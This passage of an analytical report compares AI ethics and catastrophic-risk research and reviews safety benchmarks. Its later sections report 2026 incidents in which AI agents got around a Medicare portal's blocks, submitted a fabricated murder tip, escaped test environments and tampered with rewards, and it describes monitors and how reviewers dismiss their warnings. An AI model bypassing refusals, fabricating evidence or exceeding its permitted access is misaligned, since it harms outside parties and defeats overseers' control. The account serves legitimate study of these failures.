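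In the United States, both kinds of work lost federal support together. On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had covered both tests of powerful models and discrimination. That March, Wired reported that new instructions to the American AI Safety Institute's research partners had dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness. In June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Work on weapons probably survived because it counts as national security. The new priorities of competing with other countries and regulating less did not come from people worried about extinction.

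*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) identifies two claims that the distraction argument must establish. The first is that talk of existential risk caused some change, such as more investment in AI or more influence for technology executives. The second is that this change drew effort away from present harms. The paper finds weaknesses in both claims. For example, ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment.

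It is also hard to tell why companies cut their ethics teams. Twitter got rid of its team in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team in early 2023, while laying off 10,000 people, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI. Meta broke up its responsible AI team later that year and moved most of its members to generative AI products. If companies had made these cuts to fund research on catastrophic risk, they would presumably have protected that research. But in May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its team working on control of superhuman AI, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Ethics teams and catastrophic risk teams both seem more likely to have lost resources to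 product development than to each other.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a more recent case that supports this. It says the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, moved some researchers from model training to safeguards, and paused most new product features. The effort therefore took staff from building products and models, and some of their new work would benefit ordinary business customers.

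There is no comparable evidence on whether the two kinds of work compete for funding. To find out, someone would have to ask donors what they would have funded instead, and donors may not know.

Conference papers are a rough measure of how researchers spend their time. In Silva and Oduro's count, ethics kept a roughly steady share of papers while safety expanded, so safety didn't grow by shrinking ethics' share of the field. But ethics could still have grown more slowly than it would have without safety's expansion. Safety produced 1,248 more papers in 2025 than in 2020. If a quarter of those would otherwise have been ethics papers, ethics would have had about 1,525 papers in 2025 instead of 1,213, or 7.6% of the total instead of 6.0%.

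### What frontier research gives a hospital or a bank

Work on frontier models, most obviously research on hallucination, might also help the people who use deployed tools. In "Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued that common tests encourage models to guess, because admitting uncertainty scores no better than a wrong answer. They proposed scoring that penalises confident errors. A model trained this way could help an AI scribe mark a doubtful drug name instead of inserting a plausible one, or help a bank's assistant say that it hadn't found the current fee.

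Such a model would still miss what the microphone didn't pick up, and the gaps in version numbers and recordings would remain. A lower error rate could also lead staff to check less, which would cancel some of the benefit. Suppose a scribe makes a serious error in 5% of notes and doctors catch 80% of these, so that 1% of signed notes are wrong. A new model cuts the error rate to 1%, but doctors now trust it and catch only 20%. The share of signed notes with an error falls to 0.8%. The model has become five times better, and the records have improved by a fifth. (These figures are invented, since nobody has measured how many errors doctors catch.)

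Research on sycophancy has already changed a product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days of its release because it flattered users too much. A hospital would benefit from a decision support tool that doesn't endorse a doctor's mistaken first diagnosis, and a bank from an assistant that tells a loan officer when the figures don't support an approval. But people may not act on honest advice. In the Nairobi trial, clinical officers seldom followed the tool's red alerts in full, even though most were sound. The research matters less for a basic AI scribe, because doctors rarely ask it for an opinion.

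Deployed products can also help research. OpenAI has described a method in which a reasoning model checks users' reactions in real conversations for signs that an answer failed them, even if the users didn't notice. This can reveal failures that researchers hadn't thought to test for. But it only works when the person who was let down is in the conversation. A patient whose symptom is missing from a note never sees the draft, so there is no reaction to analyse.

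Of the research on catastrophic risk, agent monitoring may transfer best to deployed tools. After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asks outside testers to state in each prompt which targets and actions are allowed, and to give the monitor the same list. A bank could use this design for an agent that pays invoices, giving both the agent and the monitor a list of approved suppliers and a spending limit.

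A monitor like this would stop a payment to an unapproved supplier but not a payment of the wrong amount to an approved one. It also gives people more to check. If a bank's agents take 100,000 actions a day and ten are harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will produce nine correct warnings and about 100 false ones. Reviewers will soon expect every warning to be false. Anthropic reports that, in its own work, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

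Monitoring an agent doesn't guarantee an audit trail either. A monitor has to read the agent's actions, but the contract between the bank and its supplier determines who keeps the record of those actions, for how long, and whether an examiner may see it.

Version control is the clearest example of how a good practice can stay inside a laboratory. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, flagged problems in more than 10% of them, and required each repaired task to pass a new review before reuse. A clinic would benefit from a similar rule for its AI scribe, under which no new model could write notes until someone had tested it. But the clinic can't impose this rule unless the supplier announces updates, and disclosure by developers is getting worse. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how applied studies report the models they test, reports that the average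 score on an index of developer transparency recently fell from 58 to 40.

### Whether safety scores measure safety

Developers usually cite benchmark scores to show that their safety research has worked. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how much of a typical safety score reflected general ability. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting improved general ability as progress on safety, for example when a company trains a larger model and advertises its higher score on a truthfulness test.

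They took 26 chat models and their results on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then found the single weighted combination of those results that best separated the models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, and used it as a score for general ability. Finally, they ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n³ − n)

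Here n is the number of models, and the formula assumes no ties. Identical rankings give 100%, and opposite rankings give −100%. For every benchmark in the table, a higher score means safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral rules | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
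| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 29% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first three safety benchmarks behaved much like additional tests of ability. The last row means that more capable models tended to flatter users more.

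This distinction should matter to a funder, because work that only reproduces what larger models will do anyway adds little, but it may not matter to a hospital, which benefits from a scribe that makes fewer mistakes whatever the reason. The results also weaken the argument that everyday failures will disappear as models improve. In 2024, bias was only loosely related to ability, and sycophancy increased with ability. One measure of calibration, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy, was also nearly unrelated to accuracy, with a correlation of 20%. A scribe that marks the words it may have gotten wrong would depend on calibration.

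Later results are more mixed. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Tests of refusal and of over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) measured something separate from general ability. But benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations between these rankings were frequently near or below zero. The results were similar for older and newer models.

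Their finding about BBQ, a common bias test, matters for anyone buying a model. One typical question says that Maria and John go to the gym together, asks who is strong, and offers "not answerable" as an option. A model may choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracks reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. A bank that relied on it could mistake good reasoning for fair treatment. (One of the study's authors acknowledges support from Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so money from donors concerned with catastrophe does sometimes help to examine ordinary bias.)

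Tests of agents have similar problems. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked safest on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. On another test, in which models judge records of agents' actions, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. It may have ranked safest on the first test partly because it was too weak to finish the tasks.

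The second benchmark, R-Judge, also has a scoring flaw. Its main score is F1, the measure used earlier for the legal citation checker. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its warnings are correct because that is the share of unsafe records. Its score is

F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored did worse than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

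Some safety benchmarks measure more than general ability, but a buyer can't assume that a given one does, or that two of them agree. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% report only or mainly pass and fail rates, and that just 36 distinguish how severe a failure is. A hospital needs that distinction because a wrong drug is a worse failure than a clumsy sentence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in the two.

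### The agent incidents of 2026

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines for an internal evaluation. A statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some of the information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent got around the blocks and reached non-public files. OpenAI says these contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence of access to patient records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent also wrote files to an internal server. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

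A month later Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, it submitted a tip saying it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. A filter marked the tip as spam, so investigators never received it.

Neither company noticed quickly.

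| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 18 June | 18 July |
| Company discovered it | 11 August, 54 days later | 28 September, 72 days later |
| Company told those affected | 10 September, another 30 days | 7 October, another 9 days |

Anthropic has also disclosed more serious cases. On 30 July it reported that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A testing partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access. In October Anthropic described milder cases. In one, a model ran commands on a university's server through a flaw in the server's software, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

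An incident counts as a deployment failure if the same model would have behaved well in a better setup, and as an alignment failure if a better model would have stopped in the same setup. Most of these incidents were failures of both kinds.

The false tip is a good example. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic as saying that its instructions banned logins, purchases and destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions". Another line in the instructions might have prevented the tip, and using an offline copy of the page would have. But a person practising on random websites wouldn't need a rule against making up evidence in a murder case. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone, so this looks like poor judgment rather than scheming.

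In the Medicare case the model's share of the blame is larger, because the portal had refused the request and the agent continued anyway. The setup still mattered, because the portal was an old system and OpenAI had let the agent work on live websites without monitoring that would have caught the breach as it happened.

Anthropic blames the July incidents on both causes, a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The models may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. They had their usual safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that protect released products. A mistaken connection can't explain a separate case, in which Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model still took unauthorised actions.

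An experiment supports part of the alignment explanation. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training tasks that it knew models could cheat on. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It behaved worse than the same model before this training and worse than several released models. This suggests that rewarding cheating can produce the kind of behaviour seen in the incidents, but it doesn't show that rewarding cheating caused them. Anthropic was studying its own models, and it was still planning an independent review with METR when it published these results.

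The incidents make it harder to separate near-term from long-term risk. Most of them happened in tests, which normally count as pre-deployment work, but these tests reached outsiders who had never agreed to take part. The immediate harm was small, yet people who study loss of control worry about agents that treat a refusal as an obstacle. The same behavior would be a problem in a bank today. If a payment system rejected a £60,000 transfer as over the limit, an invoice agent might send three transfers of £20,000 instead. A bank's auditor and a researcher studying catastrophic risk would both want the same log of that decision.

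The overlap shouldn't be exaggerated, because the published accounts describe agents pursuing narrow tasks, and nothing in them resembles an attempt to gain lasting power. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already drawn a different connection, arguing that existing AI could make other existential risks worse without reaching human-level intelligence. That is possible too, but an agent's behaviour on a website is little evidence for it.

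For other risks, work on catastrophic risk and work on deployed tools remain separate. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen doesn't show whether a clinic's AI-written notes are accurate, and an AI scribe that leaves out a patient's weight loss hasn't worked around any restriction. Governments also treat the two kinds of failure differently. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that in October American officials said they now required AI companies to notify people affected by security incidents involving their models. A missing symptom is unlikely to count as a security incident, so the patient would probably not be notified.
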